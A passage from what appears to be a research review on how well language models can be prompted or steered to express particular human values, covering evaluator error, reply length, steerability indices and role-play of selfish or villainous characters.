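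The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. Replies matched best for people whose top value was in the self-transcendence group, followed by conservation, which includes conformity. Openness to change came next, and self-enhancement, which includes power and achievement, came last. The gap between social values (the first two groups) and personal values (the last two) also appeared on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

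However, a prompt can improve the match considerably and still leave it poor. The two groups of people whom the model matched worst by default both had correlations of −0.04, which prompting raised to 0.23 and 0.26. For the group with the best default match, prompting raised the correlation from 0.24 to 0.47. The worst-matched groups gained slightly more (0.27 and 0.30, against 0.23), but still ended lower because they started so far behind. Their values were therefore hard to elicit if judged by the final correlation, but not if judged by the change.

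This helps to explain why achievement ranks first for share of headroom closed in Abbo and Belpaeme's test but is in the worst group here. It is easier for a model to add praise for success to a chat than to give advice that reflects all of an ambitious person's priorities, including the values they would sacrifice.

Security's place in the order changes between studies for other reasons. It rose easily in Abbo and Belpaeme's dialogues but had little room to rise in Kim and colleagues' test. In Hyland and colleagues' study, it rose above the neutral result, but even when the prompt affirmed security, the model gave the security of society a lower priority than the typical person did.

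The evidence that a value is hard to elicit in general is strongest for conformity, which responded least in one study and hardly moved in another. But it moved in both directions on the questionnaire, and its group came second of four in the study of personal advice. Zhang and colleagues also raised it to first place on two strong models when the prompt defined it. The models named in these value-by-value results date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show whether conformity is still hard to elicit in models released in 2026.

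The table compares the ten values across four of the studies. A dash means the study's discussion does not describe a separate pattern for the value or assign it to a clear group.

| Value | Abbo and Belpaeme: headroom closed | Kim and colleagues: movement from default | Hyland and colleagues: movement from neutral | *Personalized Alignment*: rank of value's group | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
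| Conformity | 17% | Hardly any | Both ways | 2nd of 4 | Hard in two studies |
| Stimulation | 44% | – | Both ways | 3rd of 4 | Somewhat hard in one |
| Benevolence | 48% | Both ways in most models | Both ways | 1st of 4 | Changes place |
| Tradition | 61% | – | Both ways | 2nd of 4 | Not clearly hard in any |
| Power | 63% | – | Both ways | 4th of 4 | Hard in one, by level |
| Universalism | 64% | Both ways in most models | Both ways | 1st of 4 | Hard to lower in some models |
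| Hedonism | 71% | Up, but little down | Both ways | – | Easy to raise, sometimes hard to lower |
| Security | 74% | Mostly down | Both ways | 2nd of 4 | Changes place |
| Self-direction | 75% | – | Both ways | 3rd of 4 | Not clearly hard in any |
| Achievement | 84% | – | Both ways | 4th of 4 | Changes place |

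## Could the evaluators be missing some values?

Conformity scores barely changed when software evaluated the models' written replies, but they did change on a questionnaire, which could be scored without interpreting text. One possible reason is that the models expressed conformity in their replies and the evaluators missed it.

### How detector errors shrink a measured change

A value detector can miss a value that is there or report one that is not. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of texts expressing the value that it correctly flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of texts without the value that it correctly leaves unflagged. If a share p of the replies truly express the value, the detector reports

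observed share = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

The first term counts the correct detections and the second the false alarms. Collecting the terms in p gives

observed share = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)·p

Suppose an instruction changes the true share from p₀ to p₁. The constant 1 − Sp appears both times and cancels, which leaves

observed change = (Se + Sp − 1) × (p₁ − p₀)

The factor Se + Sp − 1 lies between 0 and 1 for any detector that does better than guessing. The table shows what two invented detectors would measure if the true rate rose 50 points, from 40% to 90%.

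| Detector | Reported share at a true 40% | Reported share at a true 90% | Reported rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Se = 0.9, Sp = 0.9 | 42% | 82% | 40 points |
| Se = 0.5, Sp = 0.8 | 32% | 47% | 15 points |

With the second detector, a value that responded very well to the instruction would look almost as hard to elicit as conformity. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) mentions the classic remedy of dividing the measured effect by the shrinkage factor. Here, dividing 15 by 0.3 recovers the 50 points. The division also enlarges the uncertainty, so a sampling error of four points in either direction becomes one of about 13.

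All this assumes that the detector makes the same errors under both prompts. That may be false, because a prompt containing the word "achievement" will probably make the model write about success more openly, and open statements are easier to detect. Suppose 60% of replies express a value under both prompts and Sp is 0.9 throughout, but Se is 0.5 for the subtle replies to the neutral prompt and 0.9 for the open replies to the value prompt. The detected rate would then rise from 34% to 58%, although only the wording of the replies had changed.

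A detector's training data may make this worse. Qiu and colleagues found the scenarios for ValueNet by searching a larger collection for keywords linked to each value, so a detector trained on ValueNet may do best on replies that contain such words. It is easier to think of a natural reply to a friend that mentions success or freedom than one that mentions obedience or self-restraint.

### The detector in the dialogue experiment

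Abbo and Belpaeme tested their detector on ValueNet's labelled sentences before using it on dialogues. They report its accuracy for each value (the share of sentences it labelled correctly) and its macro-F1. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the detector finds most cases of a label and is usually right when it uses that label. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels (supporting, opposing and neutral), so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

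| Value | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Tradition | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Hedonism | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Benevolence | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Achievement | 0.64 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Stimulation | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Universalism | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Power | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Self-direction | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Security | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

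Conformity has the highest accuracy of the ten values but only a middling macro-F1, and the gap between the two is about three times the next largest. This suggests that one of the three labels is rare and that the detector recognises it badly. Mistakes on a rare label hardly lower accuracy, because there are few of them, but the label's F1 score still counts for a third of macro-F1. If the detector scored 0.85 on the two common labels, it would have to score close to zero on the third for the average to be 0.57. Weighting the three F1 scores by how common each label is gives 0.81, almost the same as the accuracy, which also suggests a rare label.

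A detector can be very accurate and still miss a value most of the times it appears. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report that BERT, a standard language model for classifying text, was 92% accurate across 54 values on the predecessor of their collection of arguments, but found on average only 19% of the cases where a value was present. Answering "no" every time would have been just as accurate, since only about 8% of the possible labels were positive.

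The effect on the conformity results depends heavily on which label the detector handles badly. If it is "opposing", the effect is probably small, because Abbo and Belpaeme count both opposing and neutral replies as lacking the value. If it is "supporting", the detector may miss many replies that do express conformity. The published scores do not show which label is affected, but low sensitivity to supporting texts is a realistic possibility. When Qiu and colleagues trained four language models on the original ValueNet data, the models found between 22% and 49% of the supporting texts, averaged over all values.

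The dialogue results limit how inaccurate the detector can be. It would report a share equal to Se if every text expressed conformity and 1 − Sp if none did, so any observed share must lie between these two numbers. The detector reported conformity in 24.9% of the original dialogues and in 51.4% of cases after the value prompt. If its error rates were the same throughout, Se is at least 0.514 and 1 − Sp is at most 0.249, so the shrinkage factor is at least 0.265. The measured rise of 10.2 points then corresponds to a true rise of at most about 38 points.

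That maximum is below the 47-point rise the detector recorded for self-direction, and self-direction's true rise would be at least that large. So if the detector's error is constant, the two values' true rises cannot be equal in percentage points.

It could change the picture for headroom. If the detector misses some conforming replies, the highest share it can ever report is Se and not 100%, so the corrected share of headroom closed is

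(q₁ − q₀) / (Se − q₀)

where q₀ and q₁ are the observed shares under the neutral prompt and the value prompt. Specificity drops out of this formula. With perfect sensitivity, conformity closes 17% of its headroom. The figure rises to 26% if Se is 0.8, to 35% if it is 0.7 and to 54% if it is 0.6. To match the uncorrected 44% for stimulation, the next-lowest value, the detector would have to miss more than a third of the replies that express conformity. That is a serious fault, but not an outlandish one for a detector of this kind.

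In the extreme case, about 61% of the results would already have expressed conformity under the neutral prompt, and all of them would have under the value prompt. This case is implausible, but it shows that a detector that misses conformity makes the value look both less common by default and less responsive to instruction than it is. Kim and colleagues, who used a different kind of evaluator, did find fairly high levels of conformity.

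Detector error may also explain why the model seemed to drop conformity so often. If the detector mistakenly found conformity in some of the starting dialogues, a correct reading afterwards would be counted as the model dropping it.

Poor detection does not explain the ordering of the ten values. If it did, values with a higher macro-F1 should close more of their headroom, but the rank correlation between the two is about −0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match in order and 0 no relationship. For plain accuracy the correlation is about −0.54, which is also in the wrong direction, though with only ten values a correlation of that size could easily be chance. Self-direction has the lowest macro-F1 and gained the most. Detector quality may explain why conformity is an outlier, but it explains little about the other nine values.

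### Which values do people label inconsistently?

A detector learns from human labels, so it can hardly be more reliable about a value than people are. Qiu and colleagues asked four workers to label each scenario and got 64.9% agreement. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48. They kept only scenarios on which at least three of the four workers agreed. This makes the labels more dependable, but it also means the detector was tested on relatively clear cases. The filter may have removed text like a friend's reply in a chat.

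Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept the harder cases. They merged the three crowdworkers' answers on each argument with a statistical method that estimates how far to trust each annotator, then checked 727 arguments by hand, including those where the method's result was close to undecided. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) uses annotations from the same project to try to predict which arguments people will label differently, treating disagreement as information about the text.

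Recognising the values in these arguments is also hard for software. *Adam-Smith at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023) describes an entry in the competition built on the collection, where models had to recognise 20 groups of values. It reports F1 scores of about 0.49 to 0.53 for several single models that the entry's developers tried without much tuning.

Labels can depend heavily on who assigns them. A later collection in the same series covers several languages, each annotated by a separate team under shared guidelines. According to *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, the French and English teams marked a value in 30% of sentences and the Hebrew team in 86%. The texts differ too, but a gap that wide probably also reflects different ideas of when a value is present. The competition's scoring also combines sentences where a value is fulfilled with sentences where it is held back,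 so a sentence about someone breaking a rule can count as conformity. Abbo and Belpaeme's detector should label the same sentence as opposition.

The best comparison between values comes from a study of social media posts. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) had 1,079 Americans rate posts from X for Schwartz's 19 narrower values on a scale from 0 to 6, after a short training and a test they had to pass. The table shows the average gap between one person's rating and the mean rating of the other people who rated the same post.

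| Broad value | Average distance from other raters |
|---|---|
| Benevolence | caring 1.62, dependability 1.51 |
| Universalism | concern for all people 1.39, tolerance 1.21, nature 0.74 |
| Hedonism | 1.33 |
| Conformity | rules 1.18, interpersonal 1.05 |
| Tradition | 1.17 |
| Self-direction | action 1.12, thought 1.10 |
| Achievement | 1.01 |
| Stimulation | 0.96 |
| Security | society 1.21, personal 0.41 |
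| Power | resources 0.69, dominance 0.65 |

The average over all 19 values was 1.11, so both halves of conformity are close to typical. People disagreed much more about benevolence and about humility (1.62), which is not in the table because it is not among the original ten values. This counts against the idea that conformity is unusually hard for people to see. It also only partly supports the idea that relational values are hard to recognise, because disagreement was among the highest for caring and dependability but below average for interpersonal conformity.

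The low figures may overstate agreement. If hardly any post expresses a value, nearly everyone rates it 0 and the distances are small, even if people would disagree about the few posts that do express it. This may be why personal security looks so easy. The rating method added to the effect, because participants saw the narrower values only after marking the broader group as present.

Overall agreement between raters was low. Epstein and colleagues compared how two people ranked the 19 values in the same post and found an average correlation of 0.20. They describe this measure as very conservative, because two people who each see only one value, and not the same one, get a correlation of about −0.05 despite agreeing on the other 17. For eight of the values, how much a rater held the value helped to predict whether the rater would see it in a post. These included achievement, stimulation and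 both forms of self-direction, power and security. Conformity was not among the eight, although interpersonal conformity was the only value for which ratings varied with the rater's age.

### Which values do language models confuse?

An LLM judge needs no labelled training corpus, but it must be able to tell similar values apart. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov et al., 2026) tested this on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten Schwartz values. Each model received the names of the values, without definitions, and chose the main one in each text. Two people also labelled every text and agreed on 62.4% of them.

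The 20 models in the main analysis chose the reference value 68% of the time. They did so most often for benevolence texts (82%) and least often for universalism texts (48%), with tradition also low at 61%. They labelled 16.5% of the conformity texts as security, but only 1.9% of the security texts as conformity. Chetvergov and colleagues examined the conformity texts that at least half of the models had labelled as security, and found that the models had mostly labelled them by the safety a rule served rather than by the rule itself.

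This kind of error could lower conformity's score in a steering test. Suppose a friend asks about scuba diving on holiday and the model, told to express conformity, advises following the dive operator's rules. An evaluator might see only security. Forcing the evaluator to choose a single value exaggerates the problem, because a detector that checks each value separately can find both in the same reply. The recognition results are also poor predictors of which values are hard to elicit. The models missed universalism most often, yet it reached 93% in Abbo and Belpaeme's dialogues. The models also often failed to recognise tradition, but the dialogues show no matching difficulty with it. This comparison is loose because the evaluators were different.

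Definitions can reduce such confusion, but they also change what counts as each value. For *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), researchers revised their judge's definitions of the ten values until its labels agreed substantially with those of human annotators (kappa of about 0.6). Several of the new definitions exclude borderline cases. Trying something new no longer counts as stimulation unless excitement or challenge is the goal, and comfort does not count as hedonism unless enjoyment is the main aim. A judge using the looser definitions would presumably find more stimulation and hedonism in the same replies. Any ranking of values therefore depends partly on how strictly each value is defined.

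LLM judges are not necessarily worse than people at identifying values. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) compares both with the average human rating on 4,503 of the posts that Epstein and colleagues collected. The typical error was 1.45 points for its LLM labeller and 1.74 points for a single person. However, a judge that closely matches the average rating can still miss the values that people tend to miss.

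### Ratings and rankings

How a judge gives its answer matters too. Kim and colleagues had several language models score 10,000 texts per Schwartz value on a scale from −10 to 10, and compared direct ratings with scores calculated from rankings.

| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that change sign between judges | 48% | 29% |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest judge | 7.1 points | 2.8 points |
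| Average change when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Agreement with ValueNet's labels on direction | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with ValueNet on which of two texts is stronger | 77.4% | 84.2% |

A change of sign means that one judge finds a text supportive of a value and another finds it opposed. This happened for nearly half the texts with direct ratings, so a study that relies on a single judge's ratings could get quite different results with another judge. Ranking is clearly better, but the sign still changed for 29% of texts, which is a lot. Judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong, and ranking improved their agreement with human labels less than it improved their consistency.

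Kim and colleagues separately checked the scores against the judgments of 25 human evaluators. The ranking-based scores for the reference texts differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 points for direct ratings by four models. When people compared two texts, their choice matched the order of the scores in 85.3% of cases. These figures combine many values, so a judge could do well on them and still handle conformity badly.

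Telling models to value conformity rather than reject it changed their scores by 2.4 points, about as much as rewording the judge's prompt did on average. Averaging over many replies should cancel much of that noise, but it would not remove a consistent bias.

Random errors are unlikely to explain Kim and colleagues' result. A judge that ordered texts at random would give average scores near zero, but conformity still averaged 4.7 when the prompt rejected it. A systematic error, such as crediting any polite reply with conformity, fits better.

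### Can a judge keep to the value it was asked about?

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that judges are easily distracted. The study tested two reward models, which score replies so that a chatbot's training can favour the better ones, and four general language models acting as judges. Each model received a description of a user and two replies to a question such as whether family is important, and had to pick the reply the user would prefer. The users' values came from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and their style preferences covered length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth.

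When the description contained everything about the user, including about 200 statements of values, the best models chose correctly about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%. The second figure is inflated because Ghate and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly when given just the relevant statements. Still, the contrast suggests that judges do much better with one clear criterion than with a long profile. Kim and colleagues' judge had the easier kind of task because it ranked texts for one value at a time.

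The test also revealed two biases that could affect how models judge conformity. When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models favoured style by an average of 33 percentage points. A judge that sensitive to style may give a courteous reply more credit for conformity than its content justifies. Without any information about the user, all six models also leaned towards replies that gave less weight to religion, national pride and respect for authority. A model with this preference may still recognise deference, so the result does not show that judges overlook conformity, but it is a reason to check whether they do.

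### What a fair test needs

Having people label the replies for each value would settle most of these questions. Labelled scenarios from another source are a poor substitute, because a detector's sensitivity to short descriptions of behaviour may differ from its sensitivity to chat. Researchers should have annotators label replies to both the neutral prompt and the value prompt, without telling them which prompt produced each reply. They could then estimate Se and Sp for each prompt, check whether the error rates are equal, and correct the measured change if they are not.

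A second evaluator should have nothing important in common with the first. The existing studies don't meet this standard because both rely on ValueNet. A better pair would be a detector trained on one set of human labels and a judge from another model family that has never been given those labels. Both should score every reply for all ten values. If telling a model to express conformity raises its security score instead of its conformity score, human labels can show whether the reply or the evaluator is responsible.

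The amount of labelling would be manageable. If a detector's sensitivity is around 0.5, 100 texts that truly express the value are enough to measure it to within about ten percentage points. Adding 100 texts that lack the value, and repeating this for ten values and two prompts, gives 4,000 texts. Epstein and colleagues found that a consensus emerges mainly with more than three or four raters, so five people per text would be sensible. That makes 20,000 judgements, fewer than the 32,370 annotations in their study.

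## Do short replies hide some values?

Even a perfect evaluator can score only what a reply contains, and a reply of one or two sentences may not have room for every value. A friend can express achievement with a single act, such as praising Tracy's hard work. Conformity more often shows in a reason for following a rule, in restraint, or in regard for other people over time, which may take more words. Abbo and Belpaeme suggest that concrete values are "easier to express in short conversational turns". If they are right, the gap between conformity and the easier values should narrow as replies get longer.

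A narrower gap would not be enough to confirm the hypothesis, though. Suppose each sentence of a reply has a 50% chance of expressing achievement and a 10% chance of expressing conformity, whatever the other sentences say. If q is the chance per sentence, a reply of n sentences expresses the value at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With two sentences, this gives 75% for achievement and 19% for conformity. With 20 sentences, it gives almost 100% and 88%. The gap shrinks from 56 points to 12, although conformity is still only one-fifth as likely as achievement in any given sentence.

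Longer replies to a neutral prompt would express conformity more often for the same reason. A better measure is the effect of the instruction at each length L:

E(L) = share expressing the value under the value prompt − share expressing it under the neutral prompt

The hypothesis that short replies hide conformity requires E for conformity to rise with reply length. If the gap between achievement and conformity narrows only because achievement has reached the top of the scale, short replies were not hiding conformity.

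### The main studies used one length each

Abbo and Belpaeme asked for "a short response" in both prompts and cut replies off at 256 tokens, roughly 190 English words. Kim and colleagues asked for no more than 100 words. Neither study varied the length, so they don't test whether short replies hide some values.

Abbo and Belpaeme's results limit how much short replies can explain. In their dialogues, a short neutral reply raised the presence of conformity from 25% to 41%, so their detector can find conformity in short text. Respect for a custom seems to need about as much explanation as respect for a rule, yet tradition reached 81% when the prompt named it. A few words can also express rule-following, as in "Duty to obey traffic laws", a phrase from Kim and colleagues' collection. Restraint is harder to express so briefly, so it is more plausible that short replies hide the interpersonal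 half of conformity.

Short replies also cannot explain why conformity stayed high in Kim and colleagues' test, where it scored 4.7 even when models were prompted to reject it. A value that short replies hide should score close to neutral. At most, the hypothesis explains the low level of conformity in the dialogues.

Kim and colleagues could get a first indication from their existing data, because reply length varied a lot below the limit. Under the prompt to reject benevolence, their published replies to the charity question run from about 30 words to nearly 90. Comparing these replies would not isolate the effect of length, because the shortest is Claude 4 Sonnet's refusal and the longest is Phi-4's compromise. Comparing long and short replies from the same model would partly avoid this problem.

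### The same models at several lengths

*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) comes closest to a real test. Nair and Wang gave models from five families 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should disclose their health status. Each dilemma had two possible actions, and each action was paired with values from a list of 301. For example, disclosing was paired with honesty and courage, and not disclosing with privacy and independence.

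In the short version, the model wrote only the action it chose. Nair and Wang treated each choice as a match between two teams of values and rated every value with TrueSkill, a method for ranking players in team games. In the long version, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected the values it preferred. GPT-4o then labelled the values in each argument. The earlier a value first appeared, on average, the higher its score.

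Preferences from the one-action answers correlated only weakly with those from the arguments. Preferences from lists of 10 and 20 arguments also agreed better with each other than either did with those from lists of five. A list of five may leave out values that a longer list includes, but it also provides less data on each value, so noise could produce the same pattern.

The scoring method makes it hard to tell whether short replies hide values. A value's score in the long version depends only on the replies that include it, so a value that is missing from most five-argument replies but comes first in the few that include it would still get a high score. The weak correlation between short and long answers could also come partly from calculating the two sets of preferences differently. The models were not told to express a particular value, so the study measures default preferences and not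 the effect of an instruction.

In a more relevant side result, Nair and Wang measured how varied the arguments for each value were by compressing them, since repetitive text compresses more. The models' preferred values had more varied arguments, and this link was stronger when the models wrote fewer arguments. Nair and Wang think this is probably because less preferred values are under-represented in short lists, while preferred values appear in lists of any length. If so, short replies do hide some values, but which ones they hide depends on the model's preferences, not on how abstract the values are.

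One of their examples involves a value close to the interpersonal half of conformity. A Qwen model rated avoidance of conflict at 20, well below respect (32) and trust (29). When it argued for avoiding conflict with a friend, it added that doing so might damage respect and trust, which weakened its case. A longer reply can therefore add objections to a value as well as support for it, and the hypothesis doesn't account for those objections.

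### Questionnaire answers and free text

Many more studies compare questionnaires with free text. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, the values models report on questionnaires often differ from those in their open-ended replies. Free text is longer than questionnaire answers, but it also differs in other ways.

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) steered models with vectors built from replies to prompts that asked the model to express a value. On Qwen2.5 7B, this raised questionnaire answers by 2.21 points on a 6-point scale, but free-form answers by only 1.04 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Both figures are averages over ten values and five languages. The table shows English results for three models and also gives each change as a share of the scale's full range (5 points for the questionnaire and 10 for free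 text).

| Model | Steering strength | Questionnaire | Share of range | Free text | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | +2.44 | 49% | +1.12 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | +1.73 | 35% | +0.45 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | +1.02 | 20% | +0.88 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 | +0.65 | 13% | +0.56 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4 | −0.30 | −6% | +0.56 | 6% |

These results don't show that longer answers weaken values, because the task, the scorer, the scale and the length all changed at once. On the questionnaire, the model's own rating was the score. For free text, Han and colleagues followed *ValueBench* (2024), which turns questionnaire statements into requests for advice. The model wrote an answer, and GPT-4o rated how far it leaned towards "yes".

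The table also shows that the difference between formats depends on how strongly the researchers steer. Doubling the strength on Llama 3.1 8B reduced the effect on the questionnaire and nearly doubled the effect on free text. Averages over ten values cannot show whether conformity caught up with the others in free text. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) reports results for individual values from a questionnaire, ValueBench and free text, but on three different scales, so subtracting one from another would be meaningless.

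Switching from choices to ratings may matter little on its own. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and chose between three ways of handling emotions. When the model instead rated each option from 1 to 5, the links between the characters' personality traits and their preferences stayed largely the same. Both formats call for short replies, which suggests that the larger differences arise when a model has to write its own answer.

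Free text does not always show a smaller effect. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards emotions such as anger and joy. It tested the model with a multiple-choice question about its current emotion and with open-ended writing, which GPT-4o labelled.

| Method | Correct emotion, multiple choice | Correct emotion, open-ended writing |
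|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100% | 75–87% |
| A vector added at two middle layers | 99% | 75% |
| A vector added at every layer | 2% | 73% |

When the vector was applied at every layer, the emotion showed in the writing but almost never in the multiple-choice answers. The questionnaire therefore does not reliably measure how much of a value or trait does not show in free text.

Personality traits can also seem to disappear in free text. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that vectors for the Big Five traits had little visible effect on open-ended answers. This judgement comes from reading the outputs, without a formal score, and some questions, such as "What are the primary colors?", gave personality little chance to show. The study also suggests that the traits may show only subtly in such scenarios, or that a context such as customer support may override the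 steering.

Steering that reliably affects answers to two-option questions may not have a similar effect in free text. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used two-option questions to choose steering settings for four models. The effects carried over well to new two-option questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945, but unevenly to free text, which Raj tested for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal and hallucination (making up facts).

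### One instruction over a hundred turns

Regard for others over time might be easier to see in a long conversation than in a long reply. Kim and colleagues ran 100-turn conversations with Gemma 3 and Qwen3. In the first turn, they told the model to strongly value or strongly reject benevolence, and they did not repeat the instruction. Each turn presented a different questionnaire item, in random order. They ran the conversation 50 times for each instruction and scored every answer separately.

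As the conversation went on, scores drifted towards neutral after both instructions, slightly faster when the model had been told to reject benevolence. So a longer conversation gives a model more chances to express a value but also weakens the effect of the instruction to express it.

The test covered only benevolence, which responds well to instruction in most models, so conformity might fade at a different rate. It also used 100 separate answers rather than one long answer that develops a line of thought. A matching conversation with no instruction would show whether the scores were drifting back to the model's default or whether long conversations make answers more neutral in general.

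### An experiment that would decide the matter

The experiment should use the same conversations, values and prompts and change only the length limit, for example to 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 words. Researchers should apply the same limits to the neutral prompt so that they can calculate E(L). They should also record the actual length of each reply, since models do not follow word limits exactly. Each test should be a single turn, so that the fading of instructions does not affect the result.

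Researchers need to check the scorer for length bias. A detector trained on single sentences may behave differently on a page of text. A judge like the one in Kim and colleagues' paper ranks replies against reference texts as short as "Rescuing people from concentration camps", and may rank a reply as more supportive of a value just because it is more detailed. Researchers can test for length bias by adding sentences unrelated to the value and seeing whether the score changes.

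They should also score the first 50 words of each 400-word reply separately. If conformity is missing there but present in the full reply, it needed the extra length. Human annotators could also mark the sentence where each value first appears. The number of words before that sentence directly measures how much length a value needs, provided the analysis also counts replies where the value never appears.

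Each model would write 55,000 replies, one for each combination of 1,000 conversations, eleven prompts (ten values and one neutral) and five lengths. In Abbo and Belpaeme's results, the instruction raised self-direction by 47 points and conformity by 10, a gap of 37. With 1,000 replies per condition, the experiment would measure a change in that gap to within roughly nine points, so it would easily detect if longer replies halved it. If conformity still rises by only about ten points at 400 words, and the scorer has passed its checks, short replies do not explain the small rise.

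## How much is explained by the character the model already has?

If longer replies do not bring out the hard-to-elicit values, the obstacle may be the character the model already has. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, considerate and unwilling to cause harm, and a model can keep much of that character when prompted to adopt a different one.

A model's existing character can make a value harder to elicit in two ways. The model may already express the value so strongly that an instruction can add little, or it may resist an instruction that goes against its character, so that its expression of the value doesn't change even though there was plenty of room for it to. Neither effect depends on how abstract the value is, since a model could have a strong default for something as concrete as pleasure or as broad as justice.

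The two effects can occur separately. In Kim and colleagues' test, security had little room to rise but was easy to lower. When the effects occur together, a value starts near the top and resists being lowered, so it hardly moves in either direction and looks as if it does not respond to instruction at all.

### An index of steerability

In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) distinguished between a model's skewed default and its resistance to steering. They tested six models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft on 32 traits and views, such as agreeableness, narcissism and the belief that the end justifies the means. The prompt gave the model one or more principles to follow, such as "It's important to keep very organized and clean." The model then answered yes or no when asked whether it would say other statements about the same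 trait.

From these answers they estimated a probability distribution for how often the model shows the trait. The index for steering towards the trait is

γ⁺ = [W(p, p_max) − W(p⁺, p_max)] / W(p_max, p_min)

Here p is the default distribution and p⁺ is the distribution after the prompt. p_max is the distribution the model would have if all its answers showed the trait, and p_min is the one it would have if none did. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The index therefore gives the distance moved towards the top as a share of the whole scale. If a model goes from showing the trait in 70% of its answers to 90%, the index is roughly 0.2. The index for steering away from the trait measures the distance moved towards the bottom in the same way.

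Because the index divides by the whole scale, it still reflects headroom. A model that starts at 70% can score at most 0.3 upwards and 0.7 downwards. The table shows average results for personality traits when the prompt contained a single principle. The last column is the sum of the two indices.

| Model | Towards the trait | Away from the trait | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
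| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3 medium | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Granite 13B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Granite 7B | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

All six models moved further away from the named traits than towards them. The 32 traits include psychopathy as well as agreeableness, so this does not mean the models were easier to make worse.

Limited room to rise could account for most of this asymmetry in Llama 3 8B. An average fall of 0.66 is possible only if the model started at least 0.66 of the way up the scale, which leaves at most 0.34 above it. The rise of 0.20 therefore covered at least 59% of the available room. The fall covered at least 82%, because a rise of 0.20 is possible only if the model started no higher than 0.80.

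Headroom cannot account for the low totals, because the starting point cancels out when the two indices are added. The total measures how much of the scale the prompts could reach, which for Granite 7B was only about a quarter. The cause could be resistance or a weak ability to follow instructions. Miehling and colleagues found that more advanced models were generally easier to steer, which favours the second explanation.

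Some models gave up an agreeable character very easily. When asked whether it often starts arguments, Llama 3 8B replied by default that it was an AI and had no personal interactions. After it was given a single principle about ignoring other people's needs, it said it loved to stir up debates.

Miehling and colleagues also describe an earlier study, *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024), which found that models are harder to steer towards personas whose traits rarely occur together. An invented example is an environmental campaigner who opposes all limits on pollution. The traits of such a persona clash with each other, whatever the model's own character. Even an instruction to express a single value can create a similar clash. If a model is told to reject other people's welfare but keeps the rest of its character, it has to write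 as a considerate assistant who rejects other people's welfare, which is also an unusual combination.

### Villains and selfish characters

A stronger test of resistance is to have models play characters who are the opposite of a helpful assistant. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sorted 800 fictional characters from an existing collection of scenes into four moral levels of 200 each. Jean Valjean, the reformed convict of *Les Misérables*, is at the top level, and Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel young king of *Game of Thrones*, is at the bottom. The prompt described the model as an expert actor and gave it the character's profile and a scene to continue.

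An LLM judge listed everything in the reply that was inconsistent with the character's traits and rated the severity of each inconsistency from 1 to 5. The score for a character was

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D_m + 0.15T

where D is the total severity, D_m is the severity of the worst inconsistency and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances to make a mistake in a longer reply.

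| Moral level | Negative traits in the profiles | All traits in the profiles | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 2 | 1,230 | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 89 | 1,227 | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 514 | 1,197 | 2.71 |
| Villains | 934 | 1,369 | 2.62 |

The largest drop, 0.43, is between flawed but good characters and egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. The further drop from egoists to villains is only 0.09, so selfishness seems to cause more of the difficulty than malice does. This fits the earlier finding in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* that models gave the least suitable advice to people who cared most about power and achievement.

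The 0.43 drop is moderate. Each point of severity lowers the score by at least half a point, so the drop corresponds to less than one extra point of severity per character. Longer profiles don't explain the drop either, since the egoists had slightly fewer traits to portray than the characters in the two levels above them.

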